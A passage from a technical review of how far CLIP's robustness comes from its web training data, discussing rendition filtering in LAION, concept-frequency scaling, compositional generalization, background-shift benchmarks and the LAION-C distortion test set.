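| LAION-200M, pruned by similarity to six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet training set | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The strict figures are lower bounds, and the true shares are probably much higher. If a classifier selects a share f of a corpus with precision P and recall r, the true share is roughly f × P / r. For LAION-200M that gives 7.9% × 0.98 / 0.35 ≈ 22%, or 19% with the recall of 41% that the classifier reached on the test images. A similar share of the 19,000 hand-labelled images were renditions (4,978, or 26%). So a fifth to a quarter of LAION-200M, or 40 to 50 million images, may be renditions.

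*Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 32.9% of the images in another part of LAION, the LAION-Aesthetic v2 5+ subset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contain artwork. This is even higher than the previous estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable. A photograph of a living room with a painting on the wall, for example, contains artwork but has the texture of a photograph.

The second row of the table matters most for the dispute about CLIP. The pruned corpus still held 12 million clear renditions (6.4% of its 187 million images), about three quarters of the number in LAION-200M.

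The test sets also mixed natural images and renditions. In samples of 1,000 images each that the team labelled by hand, 111 of DomainNet's photographs were renditions, and 101 of its paintings and 134 of its infographics were natural images. The automatic figures are less reliable here. At default thresholds, the classifiers labelled 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, and the paper lists it among the sets with at least 5% of their images from the wrong domain, but the team had found only 2.2% by hand.

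### Training without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large corpora that differed in their share of renditions. One was LAION-Natural and another was a random sample of LAION-200M. For two more, they replaced 13 million or 16 million of LAION-Natural's photographs with images from LAION-Rendition. The table shows average accuracy on the five cleaned test sets of photographs and the seven of renditions.

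| Training corpus (57 million pairs) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58% | 42.07% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on photographs was slightly higher.

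The random sample contains ambiguous images and less typical photographs as well as renditions, so comparing it with LAION-Natural does not isolate the effect of renditions. The swapped corpora give a cleaner comparison, in which replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

The researchers also divided the accuracy of the model trained on LAION-Natural by that of the model trained on a random sample of the same size. For the averages above, this ratio is 17.81 / 39.58 = 0.45. They repeated the comparison with corpora of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million pairs. At every size, the ratio was about 0.4 for most rendition sets and around 1 or higher for the photographic sets.

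The same pattern holds for effective robustness, which compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the trend line of ImageNet-trained classifiers than models trained on random LAION samples were. Classifiers trained on a photographs-only version of ImageNet did about as well as those trained on the full dataset, so the few renditions in ImageNet don't explain the position of that line.

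On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions in the training data therefore can't explain CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs.

The model did learn something about drawings from photographs. Its score of 17.81% is far above chance, which is less than 1% on test sets with 200 to 1,000 classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added growing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs, and models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. But adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a far larger number of photographs.

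The paper contradicts itself on the best ratio of renditions to photographs for a corpus meant to handle both domains. Its text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, while a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1.

### Why removing similar images had so little effect

In the earlier paper, removing the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's score on that test by only 5.4 points, and the researchers concluded that similarity could not explain CLIP's scores. In the later paper, removing renditions from the training data cut the average score on renditions by more than half. The later paper says that it "directly challenges" the earlier one, but the two sets of measurements are compatible.

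The swapped corpora suggest that once a corpus has many millions of renditions, losing some of them makes little difference. The first 13 million renditions raised accuracy by 23 points, and the next 3 million raised it by only 1.3. The pruned corpora still had at least 12 million, so losing the rest probably had little effect on their accuracy. LAION-Natural has almost none, so it misses most of the initial gain.

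The pruning result is still evidence that CLIP doesn't need a very similar training image for each test image, but not that it can do without training images in the test images' style. The explanation that CLIP generalizes because its training data is large and diverse has to be revised, since it now seems that the data must include drawings for CLIP to generalize to drawings.

It is unclear whether the pruned models relied more on less similar sketches of the same objects or on sketches of other things. LAION-Natural lacks both kinds, so training on it can't show which mattered more.

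### Could the filtering explain the drop?

The rendition classifier finds only 35% of renditions, so deleting just the images it flagged would have left most renditions in the corpus. But LAION-Natural contains only images that the other classifier confidently identified as photographs, so most of the missed renditions ended up among the 127 million discarded images.

The number of non-photographs left in LAION-Natural therefore depends on the precision of the photograph classifier, which was 98% on the validation images and 95% on the test images. At those rates, 1.1 to 2.8 million images in the dataset are not photographs, though some of these are ambiguous rather than renditions. The true number may be lower, because photographs are more common in LAION than in the validation and test images, where they made up only a third. Any remaining renditions would have helped the model, so it would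 probably score below 17.81% if trained on a corpus without them.

The classifiers are built on CLIP, so using them to judge CLIP's training data is circular. This is less of a problem than with nearest-neighbour similarity, because the researchers checked the classifiers against human labels. Precision and recall barely changed when they repeated the check with the majority labels.

The classifiers could still have made the test unfairly hard, because they kept the most typical renditions for the cleaned test sets, and those may be the hardest for a model trained on photographs. On the original test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 21.98% on renditions and the model trained on a random sample scored 40.66%. The ratio is 0.54, compared with 0.45 on the cleaned sets. Some of that increase must come from the photographs mixed into the original sets, but the drop is large even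 without cleaning.

A filter that also uses captions could catch mistakes that an image classifier misses. *Opt-In Art* describes one, built to train an image generator that has never been shown art. It first removes images whose captions contain art-related words, then those whose CLIP embeddings are close to art-related terms. In a collection of camera photographs, where one would expect little art, the caption step removed 4.7% of the images and the embedding step another 16.7%, leaving 9.11 million. Some of those removals were probably false alarms, but running the caption step on LAION-Natural would be an easy way to look for leftover renditions.

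Some things, such as dragons, appear online mostly as drawings. Filtering out renditions could remove these subjects along with the style, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for this. If missing subjects were the main cause of the drop in accuracy on drawings, accuracy on photographs of the same classes should have fallen too. In DomainNet, which uses the same 345 classes for photographs and drawings, average accuracy on photographs did not fall. A class-by-class comparison would show whether a few subjects account for an unusually large share of the drop.

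LAION-Natural is about a seventh the size of OpenAI's corpus and a twenty-fifth the size of DataComp-1B. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger corpora because the accuracy ratio was stable from 4 to 57 million pairs. Fang and colleagues found that effective robustness depends more on the source of the data than on its size, which also supports this expectation.

I would trust effective robustness further than the ratio here.

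The ratio is bound to rise eventually, because a model that already gets 90% of renditions right has less room to improve than one trained only on photographs.

A direct test at OpenAI's scale is possible. The strict photograph classifier kept 28% of LAION-200M. At the same rate, the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B would yield about 660 million photographs before deduplication. Computing power is a bigger obstacle than data, although the original experiments used fairly little of it. The team trained about 28 models in roughly 8,000 A100 GPU-hours, or under 300 per model.

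### Other styles

The experiment covers only one pair of domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect similar results for other pairs if someone can label a small set of examples to train a classifier. Labeling is harder for some test sets than for sketches. The photographs in ImageNet-A, for example, have no obvious style in common.

Kempf and colleagues came closest to replicating the LAION experiment, in their small controlled experiments on sketches described earlier. Models trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%, or 0.44 times the score of models also trained on other styles and on sketches of the tested classes. The ratio in the LAION experiment was nearly the same, though the two comparisons aren't identical.

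Training on clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, closed about 43% of the gap. This makes it harder to say when a style is absent, because a corpus with no sketches may still prepare a model for them if it contains plenty of clip art.

The benefit depends on which styles are used for training and testing. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some helped a great deal and others slightly lowered accuracy. On clip art, the model trained on every other style scored 27.4%, while one also trained on clip art of the tested classes scored 36.6%. On Quickdraw, a set of very rough doodles, no mixture of other styles gave good results. The main findings held with two other base datasets, two other image encoders and a different contrastive loss.

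In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader study, but it provides weaker evidence about domain contamination. They considered retraining CLIP without a domain too expensive, so they fine-tuned it on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and also tried to make it unlearn a domain. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on images and the other on class names. The fine-tuned model did worse on the more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76.

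That correlation comes mostly from the class names. It was −0.61 for the class-name measure alone and only −0.10 for the image measure. The scores also measure distance from ImageNet, not from OpenAI's training data for CLIP, so a dataset could be far from ImageNet even if images like its own are common on the web.

A model may learn a style poorly even when its training corpus contains that style. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some styles and tested them on others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and its correct label before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero at low alignment and nearly perfect at high alignment.

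Teterwak and colleagues call the poorly aligned images "out-of-pretraining" and released them as a benchmark. The name is misleading because alignment measures how well CLIP already handles an image, not whether similar images were in the pretraining data. LAION could contain hundreds of drawings much like a poorly aligned one. The benchmark is useful for finding images that CLIP still handles poorly after fine-tuning, but not for testing CLIP on an unfamiliar style.

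### Training from scratch

Domain contamination was a problem before CLIP. Domain generalization researchers train a classifier on several styles and test it on a held-out one, but they usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the test score comes from that pretraining.

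One study used PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each test style, it took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the other three styles, adjusting either the whole network or only the last layer.

| Held-out style | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
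| Sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Adjusting the whole network added 31 points on sketches, which ImageNet almost entirely lacks, but did not improve the score on photographs. This suggests that the score on photographs came mainly from ImageNet's own photographs. A benchmark that holds out photographs therefore mostly tests what the network had learned beforehand.

Yu and colleagues consider training from scratch the safest remedy, but only two of the common benchmarks, DomainNet and NICO++, have enough images for it. Otherwise, they suggest starting from a network trained on images without labels. They ranked ten training methods using networks first trained with or without labels, and compared these rankings with those from training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for networks trained with ImageNet's labels and 0.58 to 0.60 for those trained without labels.

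The fallback of removing the labels but keeping the images is less useful for web-scale models, because a network trained on LAION's images without their captions would still have learned from millions of drawings. LAION-Natural has about 100 times as many images as DomainNet, which makes training from scratch practical.

Collecting new test images doesn't remove domain contamination either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found signs of the same problem in models that forecast time series. They tested 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, which postdates the release of every pretrained model they tested, so none could have memorised the answers.

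The pretrained models gained most on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of the training data for one family of models, TimesFM. On those series, TimesFM ranked an average of 0.53 places above a rival family, Chronos, compared with 0.09 places above it on all other series. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference. But TimesFM's design may suit the sudden bursts in page views, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not retrain it without Wikipedia data to check.

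## Rare concepts and new combinations of familiar ones

LAION-Natural has almost no drawings, but it has photographs of most of the things that the test drawings show. A test image can also have unfamiliar content in a familiar style. A sharp photograph of a red-necked grebe, a water bird, resembles millions of other wildlife photographs, but the training data may contain no grebes. Or the data may contain many photographs of grebes, but none of a grebe on a kitchen table.

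Concept frequency, the number of training pairs in which a concept appears, measures how familiar a grebe and its name are to the model. It doesn't measure whether a combination of concepts is new, because grebes and kitchen tables could both be common in the training data without ever appearing together.

### How to count a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in several training corpora. They took the concepts from 27 test datasets, using class names where a dataset had them and otherwise the nouns in its captions or prompts. The count has three steps:

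1. **Search the captions.** They reduced words to their dictionary form, so that "eels" counts as "eel", and indexed which captions contain which words. For a name of several words, they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them.
2. **Search the images.** A tagging model called RAM++ estimated the probability that each image showed each concept, with the help of short descriptions written by GPT-4. They counted a concept as present only if the probability exceeded 0.7.
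3. **Intersect the two.** The concept's frequency is the number of pairs that pass both searches.

The intersection removes many false matches. A caption search for "letter opener" also finds "the season opener, with a letter from the coach", but the tagging model should find no letter opener in the picture. The intersection also removes pairs whose captions don't describe their images. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if the two searches found no concept in common. By this measure, 5% of pairs are misaligned in LAION-400M, 17% in both CC-3M and CC-12M (two versions of Conceptual Captions), and 36% in YFCC. They also checked 200 pairs from each corpus by eye and got similar figures, such as 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC.

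Synonyms make the count too low. A search for "ice bear", an ImageNet name for the polar bear, misses every caption that says "polar bear". GPT-4's descriptions help the tagging model recognise the animal under either name, but the caption search still misses the image-caption pair. The high threshold of 0.7 also lowers the count, because Udandarao and colleagues preferred to miss some images rather than tag the wrong ones.

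Ambiguous words can make the caption count too high. Many of the most frequent concepts had names with several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "park", or covered a wide range of things, as "dog" does. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that this explains why accuracy dipped for the most frequent concepts in CC-3M and CC-12M. Ambiguity also affects the test, since "a photo of a crane" could describe a bird or a machine. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP performed worse with ambiguous names than ordinary linear classifiers did, although larger CLIP models and more detailed prompts reduced the problem.

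### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues then compared how often each concept appeared in a model's training corpus with how well the model handled it, testing ten CLIP models on 17 classification and two retrieval datasets. In every case, performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency. They found a similar trend for 24 image generators.

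The table shows average classification accuracy for four CLIP models with the same image encoder, ViT-B/16, grouped by concept frequency.

| Training corpus | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

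A log-linear relation has the form

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

so each tenfold increase in frequency adds the same number of points, b. A line through the last three LAION-400M figures, with each placed at the middle of its range on the logarithmic scale, has a ≈ 46.0 and b ≈ 6.8. It predicts about 60% accuracy for a concept with 100 training images and 73% for one with 10,000.

An extra 100 images would raise accuracy by about 2 points on the rarer concept and by 0.03 points on the more common one. Gaining 6.8 points takes 900 extra images for the rarer concept and 90,000 for the more common one. Reaching 90% would take about 3 million images of a single concept if the trend continued that far. Udandarao and colleagues describe this pattern as linear gains requiring exponentially more data.

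A count of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't recognize a concept. In the first column, the LAION-400M model scored almost as well on concepts with a count of zero as on those with a count of 1 to 10, and a larger model (ViT-L/14) scored slightly better on the zero-count concepts (60.4% against 58.9%). The search may have missed training images, which is why Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main plots. The model may also work out an unfamiliar name from its parts, as someone who knows what a grebe looks like could pick out a red-necked grebe.

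Frequency might also predict accuracy only because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed 50 million of the most similar images from LAION-200M and trained a new model. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the log-linear trend remained. The main text says they removed images similar to the test sets, while an appendix mentions only ImageNet's validation set. If the appendix is right, many close matches to the other 16 classification test sets may have stayed in the training data. The trend also held for a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a corpus of 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

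Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder for other reasons. The 17 classification tests include CIFAR-10, where a model chooses among ten everyday categories such as "dog" and "ship", and Birdsnap, where it chooses among 500 North American bird species, so common concepts tend to come with easier choices. Easier choices can't fully explain the trend, because it also appears in retrieval, where every query has the same number of candidates. But nobody in this study changed the frequency of one concept and retrained the model, so the slope of 6.8 points describes differences between concepts and may not predict how much a concept would gain from more images.

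### A test set of rare concepts

Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the corpora, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all four. The correlation in concept frequency between any two corpora ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts on their list, including eggnog, the letter opener, the tropical kingbird and several aircraft models.

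The median concept frequency in LAION-400M is 97.5, or about one in every 4 million image-text pairs. The most common concept, "partridge", has a frequency of 9,489. The paper says that the researchers dropped concepts with a count of zero, but it also lists three with a count of zero, including the red-necked grebe.

They collected about 130,000 images from Flickr, Bing and DuckDuckGo, all dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. They used an ImageNet-style network to remove duplicates and the 5% of images least like the others. People then checked the labels, and a perceptual hash was used to remove more duplicates. Dropping unusual images suits a test of content because it leaves mostly typical photographs of rare things.

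All 40 CLIP models tested scored lower on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet, even though Let It Wag! has fewer than a third as many classes. The difference is up to 20 points according to the paper's text, but exceeds 30 for some models in its full results. In the table, DFN is a corpus selected by a trained filtering network.

| Training corpus and encoder | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
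| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| DataComp-1B, ViT-L/14 | 79.2% | 63.0% |
| DFN, ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

The log-linear trend predicts the gain from LAION-2B well, but not the gain from DataComp-1B. If rare concepts make up the same share of LAION-2B as of LAION-400M, they appear about 5.8 times as often there, which should add about 5 points for ViT-L/14. The actual gain was 4.4. DataComp-1B is 3.5 times the size of LAION-400M, so it should add about 4 points, but it added 16. Its cleaner captions may have helped. Its makers also selected images that resembled ImageNet's, and some of the concepts in Let It Wag!, such as the letter opener and the Irish wolfhound, are ImageNet classes. These concepts may be less rare in DataComp-1B, so building a long-tail test set requires counting concept frequencies again for each corpus.

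A rare name can also belong to something that looks familiar. A letter opener looks much like a knife or dagger, and an Airbus A300B4 looks like many other airliners. LAION may hold thousands of similar pictures under other names. A model that fails on the A300B4 may recognise the aircraft's appearance but fail to link it to the variant's name. Nearest-neighbour similarity would help to separate unfamiliar names from unfamiliar appearances. If the frequency is low but the similarity is high, only the name is new.

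Many rare concepts are also hard to tell apart. The test set includes many birds, including the prairie warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which an untrained person would also confuse. A fairer test of rarity would compare rare and common species within one group, such as warblers. It would be even better to delete most of the training images of a common species, retrain the model and measure how far accuracy on that species falls.

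### New pairings of class and style

In compositional generalization, a model has to handle a new combination of parts it learned separately. Kempf and colleagues tested this with classes and styles, in the experiments on sketches described earlier. They chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including lion, pizza and saxophone. Every model saw photographs of all the classes, and the researchers controlled which classes it also saw as sketches. Each model then had to label sketches of the 15 test classes, choosing from all 345 class names.

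The table gives accuracy on sketches of the 15 classes. "Other styles" means clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles.

| Sketches in the training data | Photographs only | Photographs and other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| The other 330 classes | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Classes outside the 345 | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| The other 330 classes and the 15 tested ones | 50.3% | 44.3% |

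Sketches of the other 330 classes did not help, but sketches of things outside the list of possible answers did. Kempf and colleagues made this comparison to test their shortcut explanation, since a model can't mislabel a sketch as a class that isn't among the possible answers. In another experiment, they kept the outside sketches and reduced the number of sketched classes that were also possible answers. Accuracy mostly rose as that number fell, which supports their explanation.

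When trained with the outside sketches and the other styles, the model came within 7.4 points of one that had seen the tested classes as sketches. So CLIP can combine a class and a style it has never seen together, though not as well as a pairing it has seen. The result in the second row, that partial exposure slightly lowers accuracy, is less certain. With a small vision transformer as the image encoder, accuracy was 8.2% without sketches and 8.3% with sketches of the other classes. With a different contrastive loss, partial exposure raised accuracy from 26.1% to 27.5%.

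The failure was much clearer with doodles. A model trained on all the other styles, plus doodles of the other 330 classes, recognised 50.7% of doodles of classes it had seen doodled, but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 classes it hadn't. Removing words such as "doodle" from the captions brought the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on those 15 classes was still only 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues traced which neurons mattered most for each class and found that doodles shared fewer of them with other styles. The model therefore seems to have learned a partly separate way of recognising doodles, so what it learned from photographs of lions didn't help it recognise doodles of lions.

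These experiments work only if the pairing is absent from the training data. When Kempf and colleagues used CC-12M for the photographs, training on sketches of the other classes helped slightly instead of hurting. They think this is because CC-12M already contains many sketches and clip-art images, so the training data may have included the supposedly new pairings.

### Objects that never appear together

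In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for new combinations in existing test sets instead of removing combinations from the training data. They used two retrieval benchmarks, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, in which a model has to find the image for a caption or the caption for an image. They then searched each model's training corpus for 945 nouns from the test captions, again using both caption search and image tagging.

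For a test sample x, they counted the training pairs that contain all of its objects:

f∩(x) = number of training pairs containing every object in x

A sample counts as a new combination if its objects never appear together in the corpus (f∩(x) = 0) but each appears there at least once. New combinations made up 17–44% of samples when retrieving images and 89–98% when retrieving captions. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects, which are visible in many images but often missing from the captions.

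They measured how often the correct match was among a model's top ten results. When searching for images, the models did about as well on new combinations as on known ones. They did slightly worse on new combinations when searching for captions. In both cases, performance on new combinations rose with the average frequency of the individual objects, calculated as a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

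For an object with 1,000,000 training pairs and another with 100, f_avg, the geometric mean of the two counts, is 10,000. The formula multiplies the counts because a model that recognises the two objects independently has to get both right, so its chances of success multiply. Doubling either count has the same effect on f_avg, but it takes only 100 more pairs for the rare object, compared with a million for the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns separate representations of objects and can recombine them, and that rare objects limit how well it does so.

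However, the retrieval task is a fairly easy test of combining concepts. A model can find the picture for "a dog chasing a cat" by selecting an image that contains a dog and a cat, without identifying which is chasing the other. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that performance may be harder to predict when a model has to match attributes to the right objects among several.

The definition of "new" is also broad. A picture of a man, a hat, a dog, a frisbee and a beach is new unless a single training pair contains all five, even if the corpus has thousands of pairs with any four of them. Even two fairly common objects may, by chance, never appear together. If each appears in 10,000 of 400 million pairs, independently of the other, the expected number of pairs containing both is 10,000 × 10,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.25.

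Proving that a combination is absent requires searching the whole corpus, and the search can miss examples. For LAION-400M, Udandarao and colleagues needed the equivalent of 2,070 hours on one GPU machine to tag the images and 7,200 hours on one CPU machine to index the captions. If such a search finds half of the image-caption pairs that contain a given object, and misses objects independently, it will find a quarter of the pairs that contain two given objects and only 3% of those that contain five. If the corpus has five examples of a two-object combination, the same search has a 24% chance of missing them all. Finding no examples in an automatic search is therefore good evidence that a combination is rare, but weak evidence that it is absent.

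### Attributes and backgrounds

Researchers can generate images of combinations that the web lacks. Abbasi, Rohban and Baghshah (2024) did this for ImageNet-AO, a test set of unusual attribute-object pairs, such as an object in an odd colour or material. Wiedemer and colleagues single it out as an exception because most benchmarks of this kind don't check for overlap with web-scale training data. But its images are synthetic, so a model may fail because of how an image was generated rather than because the pair is unfamiliar. The generator may also produce poor images of the pairs the test needs, because those pairs were rare in its own training data.

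*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) summarises the main result: CLIP models did better on ImageNet-AO if their embeddings were more disentangled, meaning that separate parts represented the attribute and the object. Abbasi and colleagues estimated those parts by giving the model adjectives and nouns on their own, or images generated from them. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that disentanglement caused the better scores.

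Backgrounds are a more natural source of unusual combinations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced the CounterAnimal dataset because the ImageNet variants target misleading cues in ImageNet, which may differ from those in CLIP's training data. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from the nature site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

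That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Across all 45 animals, it scored 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30 points. Models with the same encoder trained on OpenAI's data or LAION-2B dropped by about 24 points. The first model's drop was probably larger partly because its mistakes were used to choose the groups.

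Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained classifiers are more robust than CLIP on this test. The classifiers' accuracy drops less on average, but many of them are also more accurate on the easy groups. The table compares models with similar easy-group accuracy.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 64.2% | ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% |
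| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| DataComp-1B, ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

The ImageNet models' lead on the hard groups ranges from almost nothing to about 5 points. Wang and colleagues picked photographs that a CLIP model got wrong, which could explain a lead of that size. ImageNet-A was similarly built from photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong. Still, CLIP doesn't have the large advantage here that it has on the ImageNet variants.

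CounterAnimal is not a direct test of rare pairings. Its makers chose the easy and hard groups by accuracy, not by how often LAION shows each animal against each background. The hard photographs may be hard for other reasons, such as the animal's pose or distance from the camera. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey and cropping each picture to the animal. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, though part of that reduction may come from the cropping, which makes small animals larger.

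Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. They hid parts of each image from a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) to see which parts its answer depended on. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, but it relied mainly on the background in only 6.2% and 7.3% of cases, respectively. Backgrounds therefore account for less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap, whether those percentages refer to all photographs or only to the errors. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may miss cases in which the model relies mostly on the animal but the background determines which of two similar species it chooses.

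Agarwal and colleagues built an alternative test set, COVAR, that shows the same object against many backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. Using the same object removes most differences in pose and species, although the editing model may have altered the object as well as the background. An odd background also doesn't guarantee that the pairing is new to CLIP. Only a search of the training corpus could show whether it contains, for example, images of swans in living rooms.

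## Test images that the training data is unlikely to contain

Researchers can make images that a web corpus is unlikely to contain, instead of searching the corpus to show that something is missing from it. They can distort photographs in ways that are rare online, take photographs after the crawl has ended, or render and generate images by computer. All three methods can still produce images that resemble the training images in every respect except that the files are new.

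### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C's blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artefacts were unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of blurry and heavily compressed pictures, as Li, Klein and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* (ICML 2025). They searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found examples of all four types. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from pictures with these faults.

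Researchers still use these corruptions. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) measures robustness with the same four types. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o picks corruptions from a fixed list to suit each field of use. That makes the test more realistic, but realistic corruptions are also the most likely to be in web data already.

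Li and colleagues instead looked for distortions so artificial that they would be rare even in a web-scale corpus. They chose six, each at five intensities.

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a patch of another photograph that has a similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours | 4 to 20 shifted regions |
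| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, near-vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

The Mosaic numbers are described as tiles per side in the paper's text but as tile sizes in its table. Only tile sizes fit the results, since a model scored 89% at the weakest setting, which it could hardly have done with images reduced to 4 × 4 tiles.

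The researchers applied the distortions to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which gave 131,040 test images. They merged ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

They tested 58 models, but all the CLIP models in their results had been further trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the scores don't show how zero-shot CLIP would do. The difference could matter, because OpenAI's model became less accurate on most shifted test sets when OpenAI fitted it to ImageNet.

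### How far LAION-C is from LAION

Li and colleagues support their claim that LAION-C is out of distribution with a search of LAION, the models' lower accuracy, and a measurement of distance. The search covered only ImageNet-C's corruptions, and they report no such search for their own six distortions. The search is therefore evidence that corruptions like ImageNet-C's appear in LAION, but it doesn't establish whether LAION-C's distortions do.

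Images similar to those made by at least two of the six distortions already exist online. Photo mosaics are popular, and glitch art is an established style. The researchers based their Glitched distortion on a free program published on GitHub in 2020, so people could have posted pictures made with it before the LAION crawls ended. Their version is more intense than earlier ones, and the strongest glitches may still be new. To check whether LAION contains such images, one could apply each distortion to a sample of LAION images, train a classifier to recognise it, run the classifier on the whole corpus and inspect the top matches by eye.

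The argument from accuracy is that if models solve one test set almost perfectly and struggle with another, the harder one is probably further from their training data. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, scores level off near the maximum, while on LAION-C they are lower and vary widely.

But an image can be hard to classify without being distant from the training data. Nobody can classify a completely black photograph, for example, however many black images there are on the web. The researchers also set the difficulty by adjusting each distortion until either people or a model (ViT-B) did no better than chance at the highest intensity, so low accuracy at that level is a result of the design.

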